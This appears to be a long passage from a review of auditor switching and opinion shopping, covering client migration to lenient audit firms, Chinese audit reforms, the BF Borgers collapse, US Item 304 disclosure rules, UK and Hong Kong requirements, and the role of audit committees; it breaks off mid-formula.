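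In the model, auditors of these costly clients are also more likely to approve a favourable report by mistake. Companies that switch therefore pay less on average and receive favourable reports more often. Deng and colleagues advise researchers to consider this before treating a better opinion as evidence of opinion shopping. The same problem could affect Hunt's results, because companies that are hard to audit may be more likely both to leave their auditor and to have undetected errors while they stay.

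*Auditors' Life Cycle in Clients and Auditor Independence* (Nwaeze, 2025) divides the auditor's relationship with a client into phases of entry, adjustment and recursion, and concludes that new auditors are the most willing to upset a client. In an early version of the study, 64% of first-time going-concern opinions came in the auditor's first three years and only 8% came after 11 years. Auditor changes related to disputes were also most likely in the early years, even after allowing for other common causes. DeAngelo's argument suggests the opposite, that a new auditor should be the most cautious because it has the most future profit to lose, and Chung and colleagues also think new auditors are easier to pressure.

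The percentages alone are weak evidence because many troubled companies never keep an auditor for 11 years. The adjusted results are more useful, and are consistent with Lennox's finding that new auditors were slightly stricter than incumbents with companies that had clean opinions. They count against the idea that new auditors routinely give in to secure the client. But a company may change auditor as its finances begin to worsen, and the first warning would then follow soon afterward whether or not the new auditor was independent.

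The studies since 2020 have made it easier to identify companies that might leave their auditor, but they have not shown that the prospect of losing a client changed an auditor's opinion. Fixed terms, such as Belgium's three-year terms, could provide a better test. If threats of dismissal work, an auditor should be less willing to issue a going-concern warning in the third year, when the company can leave more easily, than in the second, assuming the company's condition is the same. The auditor will also know the company better by the third year, so researchers would need a comparison group of auditors with similar tenure whose terms are not about to end.

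## Clients moving to more lenient firms when auditing becomes stricter

When an audit firm starts issuing more warnings, the clients most likely to receive a new one have a reason to move to a firm that hasn't changed. If enough of them leave, stricter auditing at one firm adds few warnings across the market. Clients can move in this way even if every company thinks it deserves a clean opinion and every auditor believes in the opinions it signs.

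### A market with two audit firms

Suppose two audit firms share a market of 1,000 companies that differ only in how financially distressed they are. Each firm has 500 clients, spread evenly across the range of distress. Both give a modified opinion to any client among the 100 most distressed companies, so each issues 50. Firm A then becomes stricter and gives a modified opinion to any client among the 300 most distressed companies, while Firm B keeps its original threshold.

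If no client moved, A would issue 150 modified opinions and the market total would rise from 100 to 200. But 100 of A's clients now fall between the two thresholds, so they would get a modified opinion from A but a clean one from B. A's 50 most distressed clients have no reason to move, because B would modify its opinion on them too.

| | Before | A tightens, nobody moves | A tightens, 60 clients move | A tightens, 100 clients move |
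|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's clients | 500 | 500 | 440 | 400 |
| Firm A's modified opinions | 50 | 150 | 90 | 50 |
| Firm B's clients | 500 | 500 | 560 | 600 |
| Firm B's modified opinions | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total modified opinions | 100 | 200 | 140 | 100 |
| Share of the intended rise lost | – | 0% | 60% | 100% |

If all 100 leave, A loses a fifth of its clients and the number of modified opinions in the market stays the same. A's own figures would not show this, because its rate of modified opinions would rise from 10% (50 of 500 clients) to 12.5% (50 of 400).

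A new rule usually affects every firm, though not equally. Suppose B also becomes stricter, but only enough to issue warnings to its clients among the 150 most distressed companies. If no clients moved, total warnings would reach 225. If all 75 of A's clients between the two thresholds move to B, the total reaches only 150, and 60% of the intended increase is lost. When moving is free, the total depends only on the more lenient firm's threshold, so A could become even stricter without increasing the total.

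### China's new auditing standards

China adopted new auditing standards in 1995 to make its capital markets more credible. DeFond, Wong and Li (1999) found in *The impact of improved auditor independence on audit market concentration in China* that modified opinions then became nine times as frequent. Large auditors, which were the most likely to issue them, lost market share afterward. DeFond and colleagues call this a "flight from audit quality".

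Clients' moves to more lenient auditors offset only part of the rise in modified opinions. If every company that would have benefited had switched to an auditor that still used the old threshold, modified opinions would hardly have become more common. Either the smaller auditors also became stricter, or many clients kept their auditors.

Market share is also a rougher measure of client departures than a direct count. If large auditors have 50 of 100 listed companies as clients, and 30 of the next 100 companies to list choose a large auditor, the large auditors' share falls from 50% to 40% although no client has left. China's two stock exchanges had opened only a few years earlier, so new listings may have contributed to the decline. When a newly listed company chooses a lenient auditor, the effect on the number of warnings is much the same as when an existing client leaves a strict one.

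DeFond and colleagues conjecture that companies left because they had no incentive to hire an independent auditor, and conclude that regulation alone cannot create a market that supports independent auditors. The ownership of Chinese companies makes this plausible. According to *Audit Firm Size Effects in China’s Emerging Audit Market*, state bodies and state-owned enterprises typically held two-thirds of a listed company's shares. Private investors had more reason to want credible accounts, but the controlling shareholders and managers could ignore them. The study argues that only the less independent audit firms will survive and grow large in such a market.

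The same study suggests that from 2001 to 2003 clients were no longer moving to more lenient firms and may even have been moving to stricter ones. Larger audit firms were more likely to issue modified opinions and charged significantly higher fees. The first result is weak evidence of a reversal, because the large auditors of the 1990s were also the strictest and still lost market share. The higher fees are better evidence, since companies were apparently willing to pay more for a stricter firm. The market share figures are mixed. The ten largest firms' share of clients rose from 23.8% in 2001 to 29.2% in 2003, but their share of fees fell from 45.8% to 38.1%, a fall the study attributes to price competition among them.

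If clients did stop moving to more lenient firms, changes in ownership and boards may have contributed. Between 1996 and 2002, about 200 to 250 listed companies passed from state to private control. In 2001, the securities regulator also told companies to appoint independent directors, who became responsible for choosing the auditor.

Auditors also had new reasons to be strict. Government bodies founded and owned the early Chinese audit firms but began to give them up in 1997. *Auditor-government associations and auditor independence in China* attributes a dramatic rise in modified opinions after that year to this separation, because independent firms bore more of the risk of a bad audit. *Client importance, institutional improvements, and audit quality* finds that between 1995 and 2000, individual auditors were less likely to issue modified opinions to their more important clients. It concludes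 that stronger laws and regulation later led auditors to give more weight to the consequences of poor work than to the income from these clients. Because so many reforms came within a few years, it is hard to say how much any one of them reduced migration to lenient firms.

### Moving to a local auditor

Chan, Lin and Mo (2006), in *A political-economic analysis of auditor reporting and auditor switches*, used Chinese data from 1996 to 2002 to examine which companies moved and what they gained, which market shares do not show. They compared local auditors with auditors from elsewhere in the country. Local auditors depend more on local clients for their income and are more open to influence from the local government, which owns some of those clients.

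Chan, Lin and Mo found that local auditors tended to report favourably on companies owned by local governments. Companies with qualified opinions were more likely than those with clean ones to move from a non-local auditor to a local one, and companies owned by local governments could succeed in opinion shopping by doing so. This study is closer to the two-firm example than the evidence on market shares is, because it identifies the lenient auditors, the clients that moved to them and the better opinions that followed.

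A follow-up by Chan, Lin and Wong (2010) makes it less likely that local auditors were more favourable because they knew more about their clients. It found that local auditors in regions with weak institutions were more lenient towards these companies than non-local auditors were, and more lenient than local auditors in regions with strong institutions. Knowing more about clients should help local auditors in every region, so the difference between regions is easier to explain by political pressure, which should work best where courts and regulators are weak.

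But local governments may also be more willing to rescue failing companies in those regions. A local auditor who knew a rescue was coming would have good reason to leave out a going-concern warning. Researchers could test this by checking whether the companies that moved to local auditors survived, and how many needed public money.

### Clients that leave and clients that firms drop

American auditing also became stricter after Enron's collapse in 2001 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Auditors issued warnings about a larger share of the companies that later went bankrupt. They also had more to fear from lawsuits. Choi and colleagues cite Ghosh and Pawlewicz (2009), who found that average accounting-related settlements and the damages investors claimed rose sharply after the Act.

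Greater liability gives auditors a reason to drop clients, so a distressed company that moves from a large firm to a small one may not have chosen to leave. The subtitle of *Auditor switches in the pre- and post-Enron eras: Risk or realignment?* (Landsman, Nelson and Rountree, 2009) names two possible reasons for an audit firm to part with a client. The client may have become too risky, or the two may no longer suit each other, for example because the client has shrunk or the firm is short of staff. Neither is client migration in the sense of the two-firm example, because the company isn't looking for a more lenient auditor.

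The two-firm example suggests a way to tell whether companies are leaving to escape a warning or being dropped because they are risky. Companies trying to escape a warning should mainly be those whose distress falls between the two firms' thresholds, since the most distressed would get a warning from either firm. If audit firms are dropping risky clients, the most distressed should go first. Comparing only the average distress of companies that left and companies that stayed would miss this difference.

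Records of whether the client or the auditor ended an engagement don't reliably show who wanted the change. EY told the Wall Street Journal that it was cutting ties with many of its US public company clients to improve the quality of its work. It lost 65 clients in 2024 and gained seven, but Ideagen counts 50 of the 65 departures as dismissals by the client. Some of those clients may have wanted to leave, but a company that knows its auditor wants to go can dismiss it before it resigns. In the second quarter of that year, 14 of EY's 22 departing clients hired another Big Four firm, according to Ideagen, so most of them did not move to a small local auditor.

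When auditors drop clients, the number of warnings can also fall if those clients move to lenient firms. A regulator that sees risky companies collecting at a few small audit firms has reason to inspect those firms closely, whether the companies left their previous auditors or were dropped.

### After sanctions and inspections

Sanctions and inspections affect one audit firm more than its rivals, so they should show client migration more clearly than a law that affects every firm at once. *Audit quality following regulatory enforcement against audit firms’ exam cheating scandals* studies firms that regulators punished over exam cheating. These firms then issued more adverse internal control opinions and charged higher fees for the extra work. Clients that received the adverse opinions later restated their accounts, which suggests many of the opinions were justified. The enforcement also led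 some clients to change auditor.

This looks like the two-firm example, in which one firm becomes stricter and loses clients. But while a client could have left in search of leniency, to avoid an adverse opinion, it could also have left to avoid the higher fee or because it didn't want its accounts associated with a scandal.

Clients may leave an audit firm after a bad inspection report because they want a more credible audit, or because the firm has begun to improve and they want an easier one. A company with something to hide may not care about its auditor's overall record unless the inspectors' findings concern its own accounts. The number of departures doesn't distinguish between these motives. Comparing the new auditor's inspection results with the old one's would help, since only companies that want a credible audit would be expected to choose a firm with better results.

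An audit firm can gain clients even after a bad inspection. BF Borgers, a Colorado firm that audited mostly small companies, had 80 public company clients when its 2019 inspection began and 168 when the next one began in 2021. According to the PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022), inspectors found that the firm lacked enough evidence to support its opinion in eight of the nine audits they reviewed in 2019, and in all ten in 2021. In one audit, the firm did not test whether the client's accounts receivable existed. Four partners were responsible for all 168 clients. Inspectors choose audits partly for their risk, so the ten reviewed in 2021 may have been worse than the firm's other audits.

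BF Borgers signed up 39 new clients in 2021, and Accounting Today's *BF Borgers dominates 2021 SEC client rankings* ranks it first for the year. In January 2024, more than a year after the December 2022 inspection report, the firm still had 173 clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting*, which attributes its appeal to low fees. Its clients may also have wanted leniency, but low fees and leniency can go together, so the growth in clients cannot show which they wanted.

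### When BF Borgers closed

On 3 May 2024 the SEC charged BF Borgers and its owner with fraud and permanently suspended both from auditing public companies. The SEC (2024) found that staff had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The order covers 369 clients with filings between January 2021 and June 2023, and at least 75% of those filings relied on audits or reviews that did not meet PCAOB standards. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million without admitting or denying the findings.

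Every BF Borgers client had to leave, so their motives can't be inferred from their departures. Accounting Today's *Collapse of BF Borgers unleashes flood of new SEC audit clients* reports that 125 of the 149 clients that left in the second quarter had new auditors by the end of June. Ideagen found that they had spread across 47 firms. Over the whole year, ten firms took 88 former Borgers clients, according to Accounting Today's *Bush & Associates, KPMG take top spots for new SEC clients*. Michael Gillespie & Associates took 15, Bush & Associates 14 and Boladale Lawal 12. The largest audit firms were hardly affected.

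CPA Practice Advisor's *Semple, Marchal & Cooper is Trump Media’s New Auditor* (2024) reported that the best-known client, Donald Trump's media company, had found a Phoenix firm by 6 May. Others had more trouble, because a new auditor could not rely on their old accounts. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Media Auditor’s End Puts Corporate Clients in Market Void* (2024), many of them were likely to find the search daunting. PLI, a legal education provider, reported that if the search for an auditor delayed a former client's quarterly report, the SEC allowed 30 extra days to file instead of the usual five.

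Most of these companies chose another small firm, but this is weak evidence that they wanted leniency. They were small, they had been paying low fees, and larger firms may have turned them away. Almost any competent successor would have checked more than Borgers did. In the two-firm example, closing Firm B would send all 1,000 companies to Firm A, and the market would have 300 modified opinions. In the actual market, dozens of firms were still open and the former Borgers clients could choose among firms with many different thresholds, so closing one lenient firm has a smaller effect.

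Forcing companies to change auditors does not necessarily improve their accounts. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, some clients followed their old audit team to its new firm and others cut ties completely. In *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change*, Blouin, Grein and Rountree looked at companies with extreme discretionary accruals that cut ties, and found no significant improvement in the quality of their reporting. The new auditors may have been as lenient as Andersen, or the accruals may have reflected unusual businesses rather than lenient auditing. The result may not apply to Borgers, whose clients had often not received a real audit.

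### What limits migration

A company will move only if a clean opinion is worth more to it than the cost of getting one. Suppose the 100 clients between the thresholds in the two-firm example value a clean opinion at amounts spread evenly from zero to $500,000. If changing auditor costs $150,000 in fees and management time, 70 move. If investors' suspicion adds another $150,000 to each company's cost of moving, only 40 move, and 60% of the intended rise in modified opinions still occurs.

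The new firm's reputation affects how suspicious investors are. Kitto, Lamoreaux and Williams (2024), in *The Quality of Audit Firms Entering the Public Company Audit Market*, found that companies were willing to hire a firm with no record of auditing public companies in return for a low fee, but were also more likely to dismiss it later. They conclude that these clients wanted at least a minimum of quality and could not tell beforehand that the work would be worse. The dismissals may instead have occurred because companies that choose an auditor on price soon leave for a cheaper one. Either way, a poor reputation limits moves to lenient firms only when companies or their investors can recognise it. BF Borgers, for example, had kept its clients for years.

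Lenders can also limit migration, but only if they care who the auditor is. If a loan agreement requires only audited accounts, the borrower could comply with a report from the most lenient firm in the market. A borrower has much more reason to stay with its current auditor if the bank names acceptable auditors in the agreement or asks why borrowers change firms.

How easily clients can move also depends on the number of alternative firms. According to the study of Chinese audit firms, the ten largest audited only about 30% of listed companies there, while the Big Four audited 78% of those in the United States and earned almost all the revenue. A Chinese company could choose among 72 qualified firms in 2003. A multinational that needs a Big Four auditor has few alternatives if all four become stricter together, but small American companies have a wide choice, as shown by the 47 firms that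 took on Borgers clients. This agrees with the earlier evidence that companies shopped for internal control opinions mainly in competitive local markets.

A common inspector also limits migration by narrowing the gap between firms. When B tightened to the 150 most distressed companies in the example, migration cancelled 60% of the intended rise. If an inspector had made B tighten to 250 instead, only 25 of A's clients would gain by leaving, and migration would cancel only 14%. A listed company in the United States also can't escape the inspector by changing auditor. Ho explains in *SEC Issues Staff Statement to Assist Companies Affected by Permanent Bar* that former Borgers clients, for example, had to find a firm that was registered with the PCAOB and in good standing.

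But the inspector has to act on what it finds. BF Borgers was also registered with the PCAOB, and it could still take new clients for more than a year after an inspection report faulted all ten of the audits reviewed.

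## What companies must disclose when an auditor leaves

A listed US company that changes auditor must file a public notice under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, and its old auditor gets a chance to contradict it. Item 304 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's general rulebook on company disclosure, lists what the company must tell investors. Item 304 also covers the small companies that receive most of the going-concern warnings, because their former separate rulebook, Regulation S-B, now appears as vacant in the federal listing at eCFR.

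### How the rules developed

Before 1974, companies had to report hiring an auditor but not losing one. In December 1974, the SEC required them to report dismissals and resignations too, and to describe every disagreement with the departing auditor, even one settled to the auditor's satisfaction (Rietberg, 1988, *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping*).

The SEC intended its proposals both to inform investors and to give auditors more leverage over management, according to *Disclosure of Auditor-Client Relationships* (Seamons, 1974), an internal memo to one of the commissioners. The second aim troubled the division that reviews company filings, which doubted that the SEC should use disclosure rules to change the relationship between auditor and client.

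In 1976 the SEC weakened the requirement. A company that had already reported a disagreement now had to discuss it again only if its new auditor accepted an approach the old one had rejected. By 1978 the SEC was complaining that some companies reported no disagreements even though their former auditors' letters described some.

An SEC speech to accountants in May 1985 described opinion shopping as a growing practice. The month before, the SEC had brought a case against Broadview Financial, which it accused of overstating its revenue and net income by about $4 million. Broadview had gone to four Big Eight firms, besides its own auditor, before it found one that agreed with its accounting. In July the SEC asked for comments on three possible rules:

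- A company that changed auditor would disclose whether it had asked other accountants about specific accounting issues, or had hired one whose opinion differed from the old auditor's.
- A company would disclose any request to another accountant for an opinion on an accounting issue, even if it kept its auditor.
- A company that changed an accounting principle would name the accountants it had consulted first.

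The comments were overwhelmingly negative, and the second option was the least popular. The final rules took effect on 20 May 1988 and apply only when a company changes auditor. They broadened the definition of a disagreement and required companies to disclose reportable events, the audit committee's role and earlier consultations with the new auditor.

In 1987 the SEC had also proposed that companies disclose consultations with accountants who disagreed with the new auditor, but it dropped this from the final 1988 rules. Under those rules, Broadview would have had to disclose its consultation with the firm it hired, but not those with the four firms that had not agreed. This is a serious gap, because a series of refusals is much better evidence of opinion shopping than one agreement.

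A company could still avoid these disclosures by not filing. In March 1988 the SEC (1988) wrote to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main body, about having departing auditors notify the SEC directly. *Direct filing by accountants when there is a change of accountants* (Coulson, 1988) describes the request as covering cases in which the auditor knew that the company's notice or the auditor's letter was late. The AICPA (1988) replied that it was considering a broader rule for every auditor. The profession later adopted one, and the PCAOB kept it. The auditor must write to its former client within five business days and send the SEC a copy, so a company can't easily conceal that its auditor has left.

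### What goes into the notice

A company that dismisses its auditor on Wednesday 4 November 2026, for example, has four business days, until Tuesday 10 November, to file a notice on Form 8-K. According to the law firm Cooley's checklist, *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, the deadline applies even if the annual report is due within days, and the annual report can't replace the notice. The SEC set this deadline in 2004, and FindLaw's *SEC Accelerates and Expands Reporting of Significant Events on Form 8-K* says that companies can't extend it. A company that files late can lose the use of Form S-3.

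If the company has not yet chosen a new auditor, it files a second notice when it hires one, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. Together, the notices must cover six subjects.

| Subject | What the company must disclose | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| End of the relationship | Whether the auditor resigned or declined to stand again, or the company dismissed it, and when | The reason |
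| Past opinions | Any adverse, disclaimed, qualified or modified opinion in the last two years | A warning it expected the auditor to give next |
| Approval | Whether the audit committee, or the board if there is no committee, recommended or approved the change | Who first suggested it |
| Disagreements | Each one during the period, even if settled | Early differences that further facts resolved |
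| Reportable events | Any of four kinds of warning from the auditor | Concerns the auditor never raised |
| Consultations | Certain advice from the new auditor before it took the job | Advice from firms the company did not hire |

A going-concern paragraph counts as a modified opinion for this purpose.

The company in the example must disclose any disagreements and reportable events from 2024, 2025 and the period from 1 January to 4 November 2026. SEC staff have said that this last period runs to the day the auditor leaves. The CAQ, a US body that represents audit firms, lists this among the points staff raise most often (CAQ, 2011). If the company stopped at its last quarterly accounts, on 30 September, it would leave out the final five weeks, when a dispute was most likely to have led to the dismissal.

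A company does not have to say why it changed auditors, but if it does, SEC staff expect the former auditor's letter to confirm or dispute the reason. A company with an embarrassing reason is therefore safer saying nothing. An honest company also gains little by giving its reason, because readers can't tell its silence from any other company's.

### Disagreements and reportable events

A disagreement is a difference of opinion over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if it had not been resolved. It has to involve decision-makers, such as the finance chief and the engagement partner, but they need not have argued. The company must describe each disagreement and state whether the audit committee or board discussed it with the old auditor and whether that auditor is free to answer the new one's questions about it.

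The definition of a disagreement excludes initial differences based on incomplete facts if further information resolves them to the auditor's satisfaction. This is reasonable because a contract or a bank letter can answer many of the questions auditors raise. But it also lets an auditor who yields under pressure avoid disclosure. An auditor might doubt a refinancing plan, accept it after the client mentions putting the audit out to bid, and treat the second look at the plan as new information. If the company changes auditor the following year, the company and the former auditor can both honestly report that they had no disagreement.

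Reportable events cover warnings that the company may not have disputed. There are four kinds:

- The auditor told the company that it lacked the internal controls needed to produce reliable accounts.
- The auditor told the company that it could no longer rely on management's statements, or did not want its name associated with the accounts.
- The auditor told the company that it needed to expand the audit significantly, or had found something that might undermine the accounts if it investigated further, but left before doing so.
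- The auditor told the company that it had found something that materially affected the reliability of the accounts, and left before the company had resolved the matter.

Overstock reported a weakness of the first kind when it dismissed PwC. SEC staff treat such weaknesses as reportable even after the company has fixed them. EY's resignation letter to Super Micro closely followed the wording of the second kind.

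Posner (2011), in *NEW C&DIs re Changes in Accountants and Related Disclosure*, reports that companies must state expressly that there were no disagreements but can stay silent if there were no reportable events, meaning certain warnings from the auditor. Readers therefore have to infer from the omission that the auditor gave no such warning.

Item 304 disclosures can also omit a planned going-concern warning, the warning companies most want to avoid. Suppose an auditor tells a company in November that it expects to issue one in March, and the company dismisses the auditor without arguing. There may be no disagreement to report, and if the accounts are reliable, the fourth kind of event may not apply either. Unless the auditor had also issued a warning in the previous two years, the notice could look routine.

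A version of the 1976 rule still applies when a dispute continues after the change of auditor. If the old auditor wanted a $5 million provision for returned goods and the new one accepts $2 million on similar sales, the company may have to explain in its annual report that profit would have been $3 million lower under the old auditor's method. This is more useful to investors than the original notice because it shows how much the new treatment added to profit. The requirement applies only if the company reported the original disagreement or event.

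Two proposals that the SEC published in May 2026 could reduce what auditors have to report when they leave, although both deal with other parts of company reporting. Foley's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026) explains that one would exempt about 80% of public companies from getting an auditor's opinion on their internal controls. Auditors who examine controls less closely will find fewer weaknesses. Juarez's *SEC Publishes Proposing Release on Semiannual Reporting* (2026) says the other would let companies report every six months instead of every quarter. Overstock's dispute with Grant Thornton arose during a quarterly review, and some such disputes would surface later if companies reported half-yearly.

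### The former auditor's letter

The company must show the former auditor its notice no later than the day it files the notice, and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with it. If the letter isn't ready, the company has ten business days after filing to add it. The guide *Item 4.01 Content Requirements of SEC Form 8-K Filings* also gives this limit. The auditor can decline to write the letter, but the company must then disclose the refusal.

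Overstock's dispute with Grant Thornton in 2009 shows what the auditor's letter can add to the company's notice. Overstock filed its notice on the first business day after the dismissal, three days before the deadline. An investor who read only the notice might have thought the dispute was just about when past income should have been recorded. In its letter, Grant Thornton warned that figures already published for the current year might also be wrong.

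Investors could not tell from the two documents whether Grant Thornton had changed its mind. They would have needed the firm's notes of its discussions. But Overstock later restated its accounts, so the letter was the better guide to whether the accounts were right, which mattered most to investors.

Grant Thornton had more reason to object than most departing auditors, because a disputed notice had accused it of inconsistency and silence would have damaged its reputation. When a client thanks its auditor and reports no disagreements, the auditor risks being sued or alienating other clients if it contradicts the notice. Rietberg cites the SEC's suspicion that some auditors explain away the loss of a client to avoid ill will.

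### What the new auditor must ask

The PCAOB's standard on communications between auditors, AS 2610, requires a new auditor to question its predecessor before finally accepting the audit. It must ask about:

- anything that might bear on management's integrity
- disagreements with management over accounting, audit procedures or similar matters
- what the predecessor told the audit committee about fraud, illegal acts and internal controls
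- the company's dealings with related parties, and any significant unusual transactions
- why the predecessor thinks the company changed auditor

The answer to the last question provides information that the public notice does not have to contain. The predecessor may also tell its successor about early differences that Item 304 excludes because they do not meet the SEC's definition of a disagreement.

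Auditors owe their clients confidentiality, so the predecessor needs the company's permission to talk to the new auditor. If the company refuses or limits what the predecessor can say, the new auditor must ask why and consider what this implies about the company. The predecessor should normally answer promptly and fully. In unusual circumstances, such as a lawsuit, it may limit its answer but must make clear that it has done so.

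The inquiry comes late in the search. If several firms are bidding, the predecessor does not have to answer any of them until the company has chosen one and that firm has accepted the engagement subject to the inquiry. By then the new firm has spent money on its bid and expects several years of fees. An unfavorable answer should make the firm reconsider, but it has a financial reason to find the client's explanation convincing.

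The inquiry still helps prevent a new auditor from issuing a clean opinion out of ignorance, since the predecessor may tell it about problems such as a nervous lender. It does less to prevent leniency, because a firm that wants to please the client can ask every question and disregard the answers. Nobody outside the two firms normally sees what they discussed.

### Reasons in the United Kingdom and Hong Kong

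British law puts the duty to explain on the auditor. Under section 519 of the Companies Act 2006, an auditor that leaves a public interest company (a category that includes listed companies, banks and insurers) must always give the company a statement of its reasons and send copies to the FRC and to Companies House, the public register. If the statement contains matters that shareholders or creditors need to know, the company has 14 days to circulate it or ask a court for permission to withhold it, on the ground that the auditor is using it to publicise something defamatory.

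The British rules close one gap in the American ones, because neither the company nor the auditor can leave out the reason for the auditor's departure. British auditors also have to state their reasons in a document of their own, while American auditors mostly respond to what the company has written and may never mention a subject it left out. A British auditor can still meet the duty by truthfully citing a competitive tender, without explaining why the company held it.

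Hong Kong puts the main duty on the company. Its stock exchange requires a listed company to announce a change of auditor, give the reason and report anything in the auditor's resignation letter that shareholders should know. A company can still mislead shareholders with an accurate reason. For example, it might announce that it couldn't agree on a fee, without saying that the auditor had asked for 40% more to investigate suspicious payments. A rule that required the company to explain why the auditor had asked for more would be harder to evade.

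Requiring companies to give a reason is better than leaving it optional, because a regulator can at least test a stated reason, even if it is false. But the comparison with the United States should not rest on the number of reasons disclosed, because investors may learn no more in a country where every company cites the audit fee than in one where most companies give no reason.

### What the notices reveal

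Most American companies do not explain why they changed auditors. About 80% of the dismissals in Lennox's sample came without a reason. The reasons companies do give are often incomplete. In survey evidence from the early 1980s that Rietberg cites, 19% of auditor changes followed a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, but no company named the audit opinion as a reason. The most common explanations were lower cost and better service.

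McConnell's 1984 study, which Rietberg also cites, found that 14% of auditor changes followed a disagreement. The figure predates the broader 1988 definition of a disagreement, and it depends on what companies and auditors were willing to call one. It also covers only companies that changed auditor, so it leaves out disagreements after which the auditor stayed. If those were three times as common as disagreements followed by a departure, the filings would show only a quarter of all disagreements.

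Much of the text of these disclosures is standard. PLI reproduces a 2008 notice in which the company said it had not consulted its new auditor about any of the matters "set forth in Item 304(a)(2)(i) and (ii)", so a reader has to look up the rule to learn what the company was denying. The company then repeated its disclosure in the annual report, where it didn't belong because there had been no disagreement.

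Standard wording has some value because it commits the company to a specific denial, which the SEC can treat as a violation if it is false. An investor who knows the usual text can also quickly pick out the few notices that depart from it, even though there are about 16 auditor changes a week, according to Audit Analytics' *Auditor Changes Database*. But a company with a hidden dispute can use the same words as a company with none.

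Investors seem to react to the unusual notices. Smith and Nichols found that share prices fell after companies disclosed disagreements with their auditors. Whisenant, Sankaraguruswamy and Raghunandan (2003) found negative reactions to reportable events that cast doubt on the reliability of the accounts, but no clear reaction to those that concerned only internal controls. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, investors may have thought weak controls mattered little if the auditor had still approved the figures.

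Other early research compared companies that changed auditor with matched companies that did not. It found some negative reaction around the change but did not support the SEC's requirement to list and describe disagreements. Both findings could be true if investors become suspicious when they hear of the change and learn little more from the description. A fall in the share price is also hard to attribute to the disagreement, because a company in dispute with its auditor often has other bad news.

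### Whether disclosure deters opinion shopping

Managers who fear that reporting a disagreement will lower the share price can keep the auditor and still get the accounting they want if the auditor gives way. Suppose 100 companies are in serious disputes with their auditors. Without disclosure rules, 20 dismiss the auditor and 80 settle. With the rules, five dismiss the auditor and 95 settle. If the auditors get their way in all 15 additional settlements, the rules improve 15 sets of accounts. If the auditors give way in ten of them to keep the client, the rules improve only five, and investors lose an auditor change that might have warned them about the other ten.

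In 1974 the SEC wanted to make the first outcome more likely. An auditor who can write a damaging letter has leverage, and a company that expects the letter may decide that dismissing the auditor is not worth it. This leverage is strongest when the dispute clearly meets the definition and investors would care about it. In a dispute over an estimate, where both positions are defensible, the auditor can give in and describe the dispute as resolved.

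Lennox found signs of opinion shopping in the United States despite these rules. Disclosure may still have had an effect, since he did not measure what American companies would have done without it. Some companies may also have turned to less visible methods, such as moving to another office of the same audit firm.

The second of the SEC's 1985 options would have covered companies that shopped for an opinion and then kept their auditor. Its main drawback was that it would have discouraged honest consultations. Defenders of second opinions compare them to a patient seeing another doctor. Rietberg rejects the comparison, partly because a patient's second opinion affects only the patient, while investors rely on the company's. This is a good reason not to treat all consultations as harmless, but a weaker reason to make them all public, because a company with an unusual transaction may need expert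 advice and have no preferred answer.

Rietberg thought the 1988 rules extended a remedy that had already failed. He proposed SEC-directed centres to rule on disputed accounting questions. Their rulings would remove much of the benefit of changing auditor, since the next firm would face the same answer. They would help less with going-concern warnings, which depend on a forecast about one company and can change within weeks.

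Under section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who finds a likely illegal act with a material effect on the accounts must report to the board if management fails to deal with it properly. The company then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it does not, the auditor must do so by the end of the next business day. Under the SEC's Rule 10A-1, in the text published by FindLaw, this report does not replace the auditor's letter if the auditor later leaves. The duty to report does not depend on a dismissal, so a company cannot avoid it by persuading the auditor to stay. But the duty covers only illegal acts, and most disputes over provisions, asset lives or a company's chances of survival do not involve any.

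## Audit committees, fixed terms and rotation as limits on replacing auditors

Disclosure rules let a company replace its auditor for any reason, as long as it reports the change. Other rules restrict the decision itself. The United States has moved the decision from managers to independent directors, and some other countries have set minimum or maximum terms for auditors.

### Who hires and dismisses the auditor

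Before 2002, US managers could dismiss an auditor without the audit committee's support. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the SEC to change this. Under the SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, adopted in 2003, stock exchanges must not list a company that does not meet the Act's audit committee requirements. FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence* explains that every committee member must be independent, and that the exchanges' own rules were to take effect in 2004. The committee must be "directly responsible" for appointing, paying, retaining and overseeing the auditor, according to Mondaq's *SEC adopts standards relating to listed company audit committees*. A newly listed company needs only one independent member at first and has a year to make the whole committee independent. The rule was still in force in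 June 2026, according to eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*.

A finance director can therefore no longer dismiss a strict auditor over the committee's objections. But managers can still recommend a dismissal and influence what the committee hears about a dispute. The tests of independence are also narrow. Lennox points out that a company would not normally disclose that a committee member was a personal friend of the chief executive. And the rule does not cover companies whose shares trade outside an exchange, including many of the small, weak companies that receive going-concern warnings.

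Even an audit committee member with no ties to management may want a clean opinion, because the committee represents shareholders, who lose money if a going-concern warning makes the company more likely to fail. The committee's independence from managers protects the auditor best when managers want something that would hurt shareholders, such as inflated profits that raise their own bonuses.

### What committees did before the Act

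Lennox used companies' disclosures of audit committee approval to study how committees responded to auditor dismissals from 1996 to 1998, when managers could still overrule the committees. Of the 828 dismissals in his sample, 684 were at companies known to have an audit committee.

| | Dismissals classed as shopping | Other dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| Committee approved | 37 (37.8%) | 379 (64.7%) |
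| No approval disclosed | 61 | 207 |
| Total | 98 | 586 |

The difference is statistically significant, but a missing approval can mean either that the committee objected or that it never considered the matter. Lennox separates the two by treating a disclosed approval as the result of two steps:

chance of disclosed approval = chance the committee took part × chance it approved if it did

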